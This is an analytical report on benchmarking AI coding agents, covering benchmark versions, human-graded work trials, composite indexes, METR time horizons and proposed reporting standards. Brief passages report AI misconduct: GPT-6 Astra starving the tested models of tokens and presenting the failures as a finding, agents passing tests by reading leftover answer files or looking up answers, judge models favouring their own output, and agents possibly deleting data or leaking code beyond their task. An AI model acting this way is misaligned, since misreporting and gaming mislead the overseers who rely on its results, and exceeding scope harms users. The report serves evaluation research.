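On the hardest 50 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%, slightly below GPT-5.5. The three figures for Opus 4.8 imply that it scored about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. Opus 4.8 usually wrote mergeable code on the easiest third of the benchmark, but a reader who saw only the 13.4% might conclude that it almost never does.

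Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced these tasks in October with larger ones, including security fixes and performance work, from 55% more repositories. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Tasks also have 43% more blockers, which lowers scores even if agents get no worse at any single check. An agent with an independent 95% chance of clearing each blocker would clear all ten blockers on a task 60% of the time, but all fourteen only 49%.

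| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These scores are from 27 October. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. The new version of the benchmark separates the models more clearly, with scores spanning about 28 points, compared with 11 in the old version.

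SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third place to sixth. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) explains that Cognition built it by training Kimi K3 further, and Kimi K3 fell just as far. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0, so the benefit of Cognition's training carried over to the new tasks, which suggests that Cognition had not tuned the model to the older test. The table is also evidence against the idea that Cognition designs its benchmark to favor its own products.

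Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* includes its own implementation of FrontierCode 2.0, with 132 tasks and three attempts at each. Outsiders can now check whether another company gets similar scores from the tasks, but this can't show that maintainers in general would agree with the criteria.

Version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. An issue may report a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, and a thorough agent fixes both. Testing for this comes close to the fault that auditors found in SWE-bench, whose tests often check for things not mentioned in the issue. To address this, Cognition includes only conditions that an agent could be expected to infer from the request and the code. That rules out a secret function name, which nobody could infer. Cases like sympy-18199 remain debatable, because the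 two extra faults were in the same function as the reported one and a careful programmer might have found them.

The standard can also be higher than the one the projects applied to themselves. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found subtle faults in the original. METR's maintainers likewise rejected a third of the patches their projects had once accepted. "Mergeable" in FrontierCode is therefore closer to what a careful maintainer would want than to what projects merge.

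### Employers, companies and real pull requests

Epoch AI has tried a more direct approach by giving models its own staff's work and grading the results as it would grade an employee's. In the first round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

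Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. Scores are the average share of rubric items that the work satisfied, and at 100% Epoch would be content to leave the task to the model. At 65%, Epoch would have sent every piece of work back for revision or thrown it out. The items the models missed tended to be the harder ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a major finding about the models.

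The agents did better on clearly defined work, including coding. Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates its chart-making.

A second round in November tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had tied when graded by hand but were three points apart on the index.

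The 17-point gap is large, but it comes from only 11 tasks. If the first model scored 90% on one task and the second scored 20%, that task alone would add more than six points to the gap between their averages. Most of the work is also not programming. The result is better evidence that an index can miss large differences in the quality of open-ended work than that Fable 5.2 is the better programmer.

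Grading by hand is slow. A judge model could replace it, but Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans. A judge with that bias would give too much credit to agents built on the same model. Narrow criteria such as FrontierCode's reduce the risk, because the answer to "does every line of the warning go through the helper?" depends less on the judge's preferences than the answer to "is this good work?"

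Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) adds another kind of realism by setting tasks in private code licensed from real businesses. (RealSWE, the benchmark with requests worded like those of real users, is a separate project.) In one task, a billing service has stopped charging tax. Some of the businesses that use it set their own rate, some need a rate looked up from the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers must never be charged tax, and an address that the lookup service rejects must not block the invoice. The agent has to work out from the code how the service stores this information.

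Specific Labs ran each of eight combinations of model and harness eight times on each task. The table below lists the results next to the same models' DeepSWE scores, which all come from developers' announcements.

| Model | Harness on Real-SWE | Real-SWE | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 38.8% | 67.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 33.8% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 31.2% | 73.7% |
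| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 28.8% | – |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 23.8% | 67.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 23.8% | 75.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 18.8% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 16.2% | 72.7% |

Fable 5.1 ranks last of the seven models on DeepSWE and first on Real-SWE. The correlation between the two rankings is about −0.1, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so its results support only limited conclusions. For ten tasks with eight attempts each, Miller's formula gives a margin of error of about 20 points either way, assuming evenly spread pass rates. Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by four passes out of 80. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be explained by chance variation between runs, but the ten tasks may happen to suit Fable 5.1. The harnesses also differ, since DeepSWE normally uses one small harness for every model. Real-SWE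 does show that agents that pass about 70% of the tasks on one benchmark can fail most of the tasks on another drawn from ordinary business software.

The largest body of evidence comes from changes that agents have proposed to real projects. The AIDev dataset contains 456,000 pull requests by coding agents in 61,000 repositories. Gorinova and colleagues cite acceptance rates of 35–64% from this dataset and contrast them with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

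This comparison is rough. Maintainers also close pull requests because someone else has fixed the problem or because they don't want the feature, and neither reason reflects the quality of the code. Other factors can raise the acceptance rate, since people may discard an agent's worst attempts before submitting anything and may revise a pull request several times before it is merged. The tasks differ too. Most importantly, the rates need a human baseline. An acceptance rate of 64% is close to the 68% of human patches that METR's reviewers accepted, but it would be well below the human rate if maintainers accept 90% of human pull requests in the same repositories.

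### What most tests leave out

Real requests are often vague, while benchmark tasks tend to spell everything out. Cognition gives the example of a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task in which the agent must write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions specify which features the agent can skip, how to compare unusual values and how much faster the result must be (at least 5,000 times). FrontierCode's descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, which leaves more for the agent to work out. But FrontierCode's agent works alone, so it can't earn credit for asking a good question, which is often the best response to an unclear request.

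The agent also can't revise its patch after a review. Suppose a maintainer accepts 40% of one agent's patches immediately and nearly all the rest after one comment, while another agent gets 50% accepted immediately but can't make use of comments. Most maintainers would prefer the first agent, but the second would score higher on every measure in this section except AIDev's acceptance rates. METR suggests comparing how long agents and humans take to reach a finished patch, including the rounds of review. Such a test would need a reviewer for every round, and a simulated reviewer would reintroduce judge errors.

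Long-term maintenance is even harder to test because the damage may take months to appear. Gorinova and colleagues point out that an agent can pass every test while duplicating existing code or adding a design that doesn't fit the project. They suggest tracking outcomes after the merge, such as how often someone has to undo a change and how often it causes a failure in use. These outcomes are close to what users care about, but they arrive late and are hard to trace to one change. FrontierCode's LOG_WARNING blocker is a prediction of such maintenance problems, and nobody has checked how often such predictions are right.

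A maintainer's approval does not mean that code is secure, either. While preparing FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition had an agent audit the tasks, and it found a vulnerability in code that one project had already merged. Cognition reported it to the maintainers after human review. Ordinary tests can miss such vulnerabilities because they try the inputs their authors had in mind, and attackers look for inputs nobody considered. Version 2.0's security tasks address part of this problem, but an agent can also introduce a weakness while adding a feature unrelated to security.

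Finally, a grader that examines only the finished patch misses what the agent did while producing it. FrontierCode's scope limits can detect an edit to the wrong file, but if the patch is small and tidy, they can't detect that the agent deleted a database, read a password it didn't need or sent company code to an outside service. To judge whether an agent stayed within its authorised task, evaluators need the full record of its actions and a clear statement of what it was allowed to do. They already read such records to catch agents that look up answers, so they could check for these actions at the same time.

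## Combining several benchmarks into one number

An agent that leads on one test often trails on another, and few readers have time to study a dozen leaderboards. Several organisations therefore combine the results into one figure. Artificial Analysis averages three coding benchmarks, Epoch AI estimates a model's general ability from whatever scores are available, and METR expresses results in terms of how long tasks take humans.

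### An average of three benchmarks

Artificial Analysis calls its average the Coding Agent Index. Version 2.1, from November 2026, has these components:

| Component | Work | Tasks | Score for an attempt | Index points per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Changing a repository | 132 | 0 if a blocker fails, otherwise 70–100% | 0.25 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Using the command line | 66 | Pass or fail | 0.51 |
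| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | Answering questions about a codebase | 124 | Pass if the answer meets every criterion | 0.27 |

Each agent attempts every task three times. Artificial Analysis averages the three attempts, then the tasks in each benchmark, and finally the three benchmark scores with equal weight. Because Terminal-Bench has half as many tasks as FrontierCode, each of its tasks counts twice as much.

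Averaging makes the result more precise, since an agent that gets unlucky tasks in one benchmark may get lucky ones in another. If pass rates are spread evenly, as in Miller's example, and FrontierCode's scores are treated as passes and failures, the margin is about nine points either way for a 50% score on Terminal-Bench alone and about 4.3 for the index. A two-point lead on the index is still weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

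The index page also shows each agent's cost, token use and running time per task, the share of all attempts that passed the benchmark's checks but scored zero for cheating, and safety refusals. An attempt that ends in a refusal scores zero, so refusals on 2% of attempts can lower an agent's index score by at most two points. If the agent instead hands the task to another model, the finished work counts as usual.

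### Choosing the weights

Suppose two agents have these scores:

| | Repository changes | Terminal work | Codebase questions | Equal weights | Weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50.0 | 46.0 |
| Agent B | 40 | 50 | 55 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

A leads by 1.7 points with equal weights. A team that mostly wants explanations of an old codebase might use the second set of weights, and B then leads by five. A is 10 points better at each of the first two kinds of work and B is 15 points better at the third. If w is the weight on questions, A's lead is

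10 × (1 − w) − 15 × w = 10 − 25w

B therefore leads whenever questions make up more than 40% of the total. Equal weights are easy to explain and hard to manipulate, but nothing in the data justifies them. Artificial Analysis warns that a higher index score doesn't make an agent the best for every workflow. It also publishes the component scores, so buyers can apply their own weights.

A benchmark's influence on the ranking also depends on how far apart its scores are, not only on its stated weight. A test on which every agent scores about 50% adds about the same amount to every total, so it has little effect on the order. Models' scores are much further apart on FrontierCode 2.0 than on version 1.1, so moving to the newer version increased FrontierCode's influence on the ranking, although its weight stayed at one third.

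### What happens when the components change

Artificial Analysis has published eight versions of the index since May 2026. The main changes were:

| Version | Repository changes | Terminal work | Codebase questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May | SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| 1.1, June | DeepSWE 1.0 | – | – |
| 1.2, July | – | – | Every criterion now required |
| 1.4, August | – | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | – |
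| 1.5, September | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | New judging model |
| 2.0, October | FrontierCode 1.1 | – | New judge, some criteria reworded |
| 2.1, November | FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | – |

These changes were reasonable, because auditors had found serious flaws in SWE-Bench Pro and the best agents were close to the ceiling on Terminal-Bench 2.1. But scores from May and November are results on different tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for instance, scores about 72 points lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than on version 2.1. That drop alone would lower a three-part average by about 24 points, with no change in the model.

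A new component can reorder the agents on an index if it lowers some scores more than others. Claude Opus 5.5 led Cognition's SWE-2 by 4.6 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and by 21.6 on FrontierCode 2.0, and that change alone would widen its lead on the index by 5.7 points. Artificial Analysis therefore says that scores are best compared within the current set of components. Tracking progress across versions requires running the same agents on both the old and new tests and working out how the two sets of scores relate.

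### A scale fitted to overlapping results

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this for many benchmarks at once. It borrows from educational testing, where statisticians compare students who sat exams of different difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21:

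| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes an increase of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Because scores rise more steeply on ARC-AGI, it separates models well when their ability is near its difficulty, but poorly when they are far above or below it.

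Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the published scores, using a Bayesian method that gives each model a range of plausible values. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to them.

Two models can be compared without a common test if a third model has been run on both of their tests. Suppose benchmarks P and Q both have a slope of 0.1, and model M, with a capability of 150, scores 50% on P and 27% on Q. The formula then gives P a difficulty of 150 and Q a difficulty of 160, because 1 / (1 + e) is 0.27. Model X was run only on P and scored 73%, which corresponds to a capability of 160. Model Y was run only on Q and scored 50%, which also corresponds to 160.

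The comparison between X and Y depends on M, because without it nothing in the data would fix the difficulty of one test relative to the other. If M is especially strong at the work in Q, its 27% makes Q look too easy. Suppose an ordinary model with a capability of 150 would have scored 18% on Q. Then Q's difficulty and Y's capability are both 165, which puts Y five points ahead of X.

Real data contain many such links, though most combinations of model and benchmark have no score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or 19% of the possible combinations. The current index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, the range in which scores are most informative about capability.

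Ho and colleagues found two weaknesses in how the benchmarks are linked. The newest benchmarks have few high scores, so the fit tends to overestimate their difficulty. Many scores also come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models, so a better harness can raise a model's estimated ability. The choice of benchmarks also implicitly weights the combined number. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves, for example, would roughly double its influence.

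Because Epoch AI fits all the results jointly, a model's ECI can change when other models' results are added. Developers can also publish only flattering scores or train towards popular tests. Epoch AI reduces the effect of selective publication by adding its own runs and results from independent leaderboards, which report scores whether or not they favour the developer. These additions don't help if a model has been tuned to the tests.

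### Human working time as the scale

An ECI of 160 has no meaning outside the ECI scale. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it is measured in minutes or hours. It is how long a skilled person needs to complete tasks at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time.

METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two. The agent then makes six attempts at each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first choose a suitable harness for each model on a small set of practice tasks, and people review attempts that look like cheating. METR then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

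log(p / (1 − p)) = k × log₂(H / t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, k is the steepness of the curve and H is the time horizon. When t equals H, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%. The formula has the same form as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of human time in place of a fitted difficulty.

If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a k of 0.6, each doubling of a task's length divides the agent's odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. For an 80% chance of success, the task has to be about five times shorter, or about 24 minutes. This 80% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon to someone who wants to leave the agent unsupervised.

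The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the agent passes every two-hour task half the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

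By early 2026, the tasks were becoming too short to measure the best agents well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were that long, and METR had often estimated how long they would take a human instead of measuring it. In May, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

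*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's update on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. An agent's time horizon on automatically tested tasks is therefore a poor guide to how it handles work that only a person can assess.

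### Disputes over the time horizon

The unit is easy to understand, but equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. METR assumed that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, allowing difficulty to follow any rising curve. On the same logarithmic scale, the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line.

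Human times are uncertain too, but METR's calculation treats them as exact. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measured time and used an expert's figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates how this uncertainty affects the horizons. If all the human times are off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%.

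The doubling time of the horizons changed much less, by under 10% in every variation, because multiplying all human times by the same number changes every model's horizon by the same factor. An error that grows with task length, however, would affect the doubling time. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, the human times for long tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

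The harshest criticism compares the horizon with what agents do at work. Naam (2026) finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. But Naam estimated the METR horizons from models' ECI scores, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, which come with complete instructions and an automatic test.

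An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as written. Suppose 15% of the jobs that staff hand to an agent are impossible or too vague. To succeed on 80% of all jobs, the agent must then succeed on 94% of the rest (0.80 / 0.85). With the two-hour horizon and the slope used above, this cuts its 80% horizon from 24 minutes to about 5. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a fivefold gap, but hardly a 33-fold one. Most of the gap probably comes from the difference between tidy test tasks and ordinary work. METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a day of an experienced employee's job.

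### Do the benchmarks measure the same thing?

If models that do well on one benchmark do well on all of them, the choice of components and weights hardly matters. Epoch AI found a good deal of agreement in its benchmark data, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order. The figure is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

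Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the pattern behind these correlations. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and all the weights the paper lists for it are positive and of similar size, so it looks like a general ability. The second component is barely distinguishable from noise. It is higher for models that do well on computer-use and other agentic tasks and badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all from Anthropic, which is why the paper calls it "Claudiness".

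This supports one number as a rough summary of how far models have come. It is much weaker support for using that number to choose between two leading agents, because the correlations include models released years apart. Nearly any test ranks a 2019 model below a 2025 one. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a general ability and an independent part specific to that benchmark. The correlation between two such benchmarks is

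variance of general ability / (variance of general ability + variance of the specific part)

If the part of each score specific to its benchmark has a standard deviation of 4 points, and general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models, the correlation between two benchmarks is 100 / 116, or 0.86. Among the leading models, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 2 points, which would lower the correlation to 4 / 20, or 0.2, even though the benchmarks are the same. This narrower range could explain the near-zero correlation between DeepSWE and Real-SWE among seven recent models, but so could chance, because Real-SWE has only ten tasks.

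Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering show such differences more directly. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimate the model's capability from one field's benchmarks alone. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compared two models that were close on the general scale:

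| Model | General ECI | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra ranked first partly because of its mathematics score of 170, a record at the time. A programmer who chose it for its rank would have picked the model with the lower coding score. On a benchmark of suitable difficulty, a difference of three ECI points corresponds to about 6 percentage points with WeirdML's slope and about 16 with ARC-AGI's.

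One reversal between two models could be luck, especially since a domain score can be based on only two benchmarks. But Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds the same strength in coding across most generations of Claude. The weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both have math scores within a point of their general scores.

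Even a score that combines only coding benchmarks hides differences among them. Fable 5.1 is ahead of Astra on Epoch AI's software scale and on Real-SWE, within a point of it on FrontierCode 1.1, and well behind it on DeepSWE.

Nobody yet knows why the benchmarks agree as much as they do. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything, or developers may train for each kind of task separately and improve them all at about the same rate. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation. If the first is right, a high index is a much better sign that a model will do well on work no developer has trained for.

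### Narrow leaderboards and broad indexes

A narrow leaderboard can show how often a particular agent completes a particular kind of work, in a named harness and at a known price. Readers can look at sample tasks and decide how closely they resemble the intended use. An ECI value is harder to relate to a particular use, because it combines a model's results from many harnesses and includes subjects a programmer may never need. The Coding Agent Index falls between the two, since each score belongs to a named agent with known settings, but two agents with the same average may have opposite strengths.

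A broad index tracks progress over years better than a single benchmark, which eventually becomes too easy. It also allows comparisons between models that were never run on the same test, and it depends less on the faults of any one benchmark. When Ho and colleagues predicted METR's time horizons for models left out of the fit, their general scale explained 85% of the variation. The median for single benchmarks was 62%, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average for every model. The comparison covers few models, but it suggests that SWE-bench Verified, the most quoted coding score of 2025, was a poor guide to how long a task an agent could handle.

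Epoch AI can also use a model's ECI to predict its score on each benchmark, and a large gap between the predicted and actual scores is worth investigating. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. A model may beat its prediction because its developer concentrated on coding, because it ran in a better harness, or because it had memorized the fixes. Running it on new tasks of the same kind, in a common harness, would help distinguish these explanations.

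## What a single standard would have to specify

Telling these explanations apart takes details that rarely accompany a published score, such as the harness version, the network settings and the age of the tasks. Many people want a standard that would supply them, but they use the word for three different things:

- A common reporting format lists what an evaluator must disclose about a run. Claude Opus 5 might still score 26.9% on AutomationBench in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's, but readers could see what the companies had done differently.
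- A common protocol also fixes how evaluators run a benchmark: the harness, the limits, the number of attempts and the treatment of crashes. Scores on that benchmark become comparable, but they are still only as good as its tasks and tests.
- One common test also fixes the tasks and the grader for everyone. Companies could no longer pick the benchmarks they win, but every score would share that test's faults.

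### Reporting formats

Epoch AI measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55%, plus or minus three points, on a science test where Anthropic had reported 65%. It attributed the gap to different settings but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

Published benchmark results usually lack information needed to repeat them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the source left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had reported the same result, the outside evaluator had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developer none. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations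 had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

Reuel and colleagues propose a card that combines a description of the benchmark, a record of the run and information about the model. Each score also gets a path with up to five levels: the family of benchmarks, any composite it belongs to, the benchmark itself, the part the evaluator used and the scoring rule. The paths would distinguish Gemini 3.8 Flash's 61.6% on SWE-Bench Pro from its 94.9% on the repaired version.

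The run data come from Every Eval Ever, a shared file format and public collection of results to which thirty organisations have contributed. It has converters for several popular evaluation programs, so evaluators don't have to copy their settings into a form by hand. Reuel and colleagues observe that few people have adopted earlier documentation forms that needed such manual work. The format still accepts incomplete records, and its check for whether a run is repeatable relies mainly on settings that describe how a model generates text, such as temperature, reply length and prompt template. A coding agent's record also needs to describe the harness, the machine and the network access.

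Gorinova and colleagues propose that leaderboards require some of this. Each submission would name the model, the harness version, the task-set version and a hash of the environment, a short fingerprint computed from its files that changes if any file changes. Each would also include at least one comparison that holds the model fixed and varies something else, such as the harness. CAIS made that kind of comparison when it ran OpenAI's models in both Codex and Terminus-2. Artificial Analysis already follows part of the proposal by giving a separate row to every combination of an agent and the settings that change its behaviour.

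A complete record of a run is little help if the benchmark is faulty. Ganhotra therefore proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", under which four things would accompany a score:

- the results of reviewing the tasks, including what the reviewers removed
- the requirements that the tests enforce but the task descriptions omit
- the steps taken against leaked answers
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

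The rule would also cover companies' internal tests. Ganhotra published it only in November 2026, and current practice meets only part of it. Anthropic has reported scores with possibly memorised tasks removed. OpenAI published the findings of its two audits but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can calculate a second score on the tasks it considered sound.

Epoch AI condenses this kind of evidence into a quality label next to a benchmark's name. It labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info". A separate label for missing evidence is useful because a secret benchmark can otherwise look clean when outsiders simply haven't been able to find its faults. But neither benchmark's page gives the criteria for its label. Readers can't tell whether "Flawed" refers to the 5–10% of tasks that Epoch AI estimated are invalid, to contamination, or to both. Repairing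 the tests would fix the invalid tasks but not the contamination.

### Checklists and protocols

Other proposals concern how to build a benchmark. *BetterBench* (2024) scores 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and finds large differences in quality, with serious problems in some of the most popular ones. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) makes eight recommendations, beginning with defining the ability to be measured and ending with justifying the claim that the benchmark measures it.

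The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, is closer to coding agents. Its two main criteria separate faults that people often treat as one. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability in question. A hidden test that demands an unguessable function name violates this criterion. Outcome validity means that a pass reflects a real solution, which a weak test doesn't ensure. The checklist also covers what a benchmark's makers should disclose. The government network described below refers evaluators of agents to it.

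Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard also runs the tests. Its 2025 launch paper reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. Shared software runs the agents and records their costs and accuracy.

A protocol also has to settle details that headlines omit, such as how to score attempts blocked on safety grounds. Artificial Analysis repeats an attempt up to ten times if the company hosting the model blocks it, and gives it zero if every repeat is blocked. If a company's filter blocked a fifth of attempts at random, its agent would lose almost none of its passes under this rule, but a fifth of them under a rule with no repeats.

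### What governments have published

The main American document is NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for evaluating both language models and agents. NIST announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offers its researchers' findings on how reliably agents behave, which a single average score doesn't capture. A companion NIST report on margins of error, AI 800-3, uses 22 AI models to show how a statistical model can estimate each question's difficulty and separate the sources of variation in a score.

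The January draft of NIST AI 800-2 has already shaped international guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still cited it in July 2026. The network's members are government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The paper's most useful rule for coding benchmarks is that evaluators should always grade every model's work in the same way, but let their aim determine how strictly they standardise prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model can do.

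The network's document leaves out agent evaluations, on the grounds that harness design, reliability and sealed environments need separate treatment. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members discussed open problems in evaluating agents when they met in Seoul that month. Official guidance therefore covers general good practice but does not yet provide a protocol for coding agents.

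NIST is supporting both common tests and custom ones. In July it launched AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme that scores models on data their developers never see. Defense One (2026) describes its goal as a universal rubric for judging what models can do. The programme starts with models that interpret images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST plans to add language processing, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Two weeks later, ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) described a NIST draft, AI 200-2, which helps organisations design their own assessments instead of relying on a test meant for everyone.

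### A sample record

The table combines these proposals into one record for a coding agent. Every name and value in it is invented.

| Field | Sample entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Task set and version | ExampleBench 2.1: 200 tasks from 50 private repositories, 50 of them kept from version 2.0 |
| Task review | Two engineers per task; 12 tasks removed; reasons published |
| Model | Model X, version of 4 May 2026, through its developer's own service |
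| Harness | CommonHarness 3.2, default prompts and tools |
| Effort and sampling | "High"; developer's default temperature |
| Resources and limits | 8 GB of memory guaranteed, 16 GB allowed; 4 processor cores; 4 hours |
| Environment | Container hash 7c1e…; later repository history removed |
| Network access | Sites that distribute software packages only |
| Attempts | 5 per task, 1,000 in all; 7 repeated after machine failures |
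| Score | 57.2% pass@1; all five attempts pass on 39% of tasks |
| 95% interval | 55.4–59.0% for new runs on these tasks; 51.0–63.4% for similar tasks |
| Grader error rates | False acceptance 5.5%; false rejection 6.6% |
| Integrity violations | 14 attempts passed by reading a leftover answer file and scored zero |
| Results by type of work | Bug fixes 72% (80 tasks); new features 54% (70); restructuring 38% (50) |
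| Cost | $3.10 per attempt; $5.42 per solved attempt |
| Time | Median of 21 minutes per attempt |
| Second harness | Developer's own: 61% on the 50 kept tasks, against 58% in CommonHarness |
| Who ran it and who paid | Independent laboratory; flat fee from the developer |

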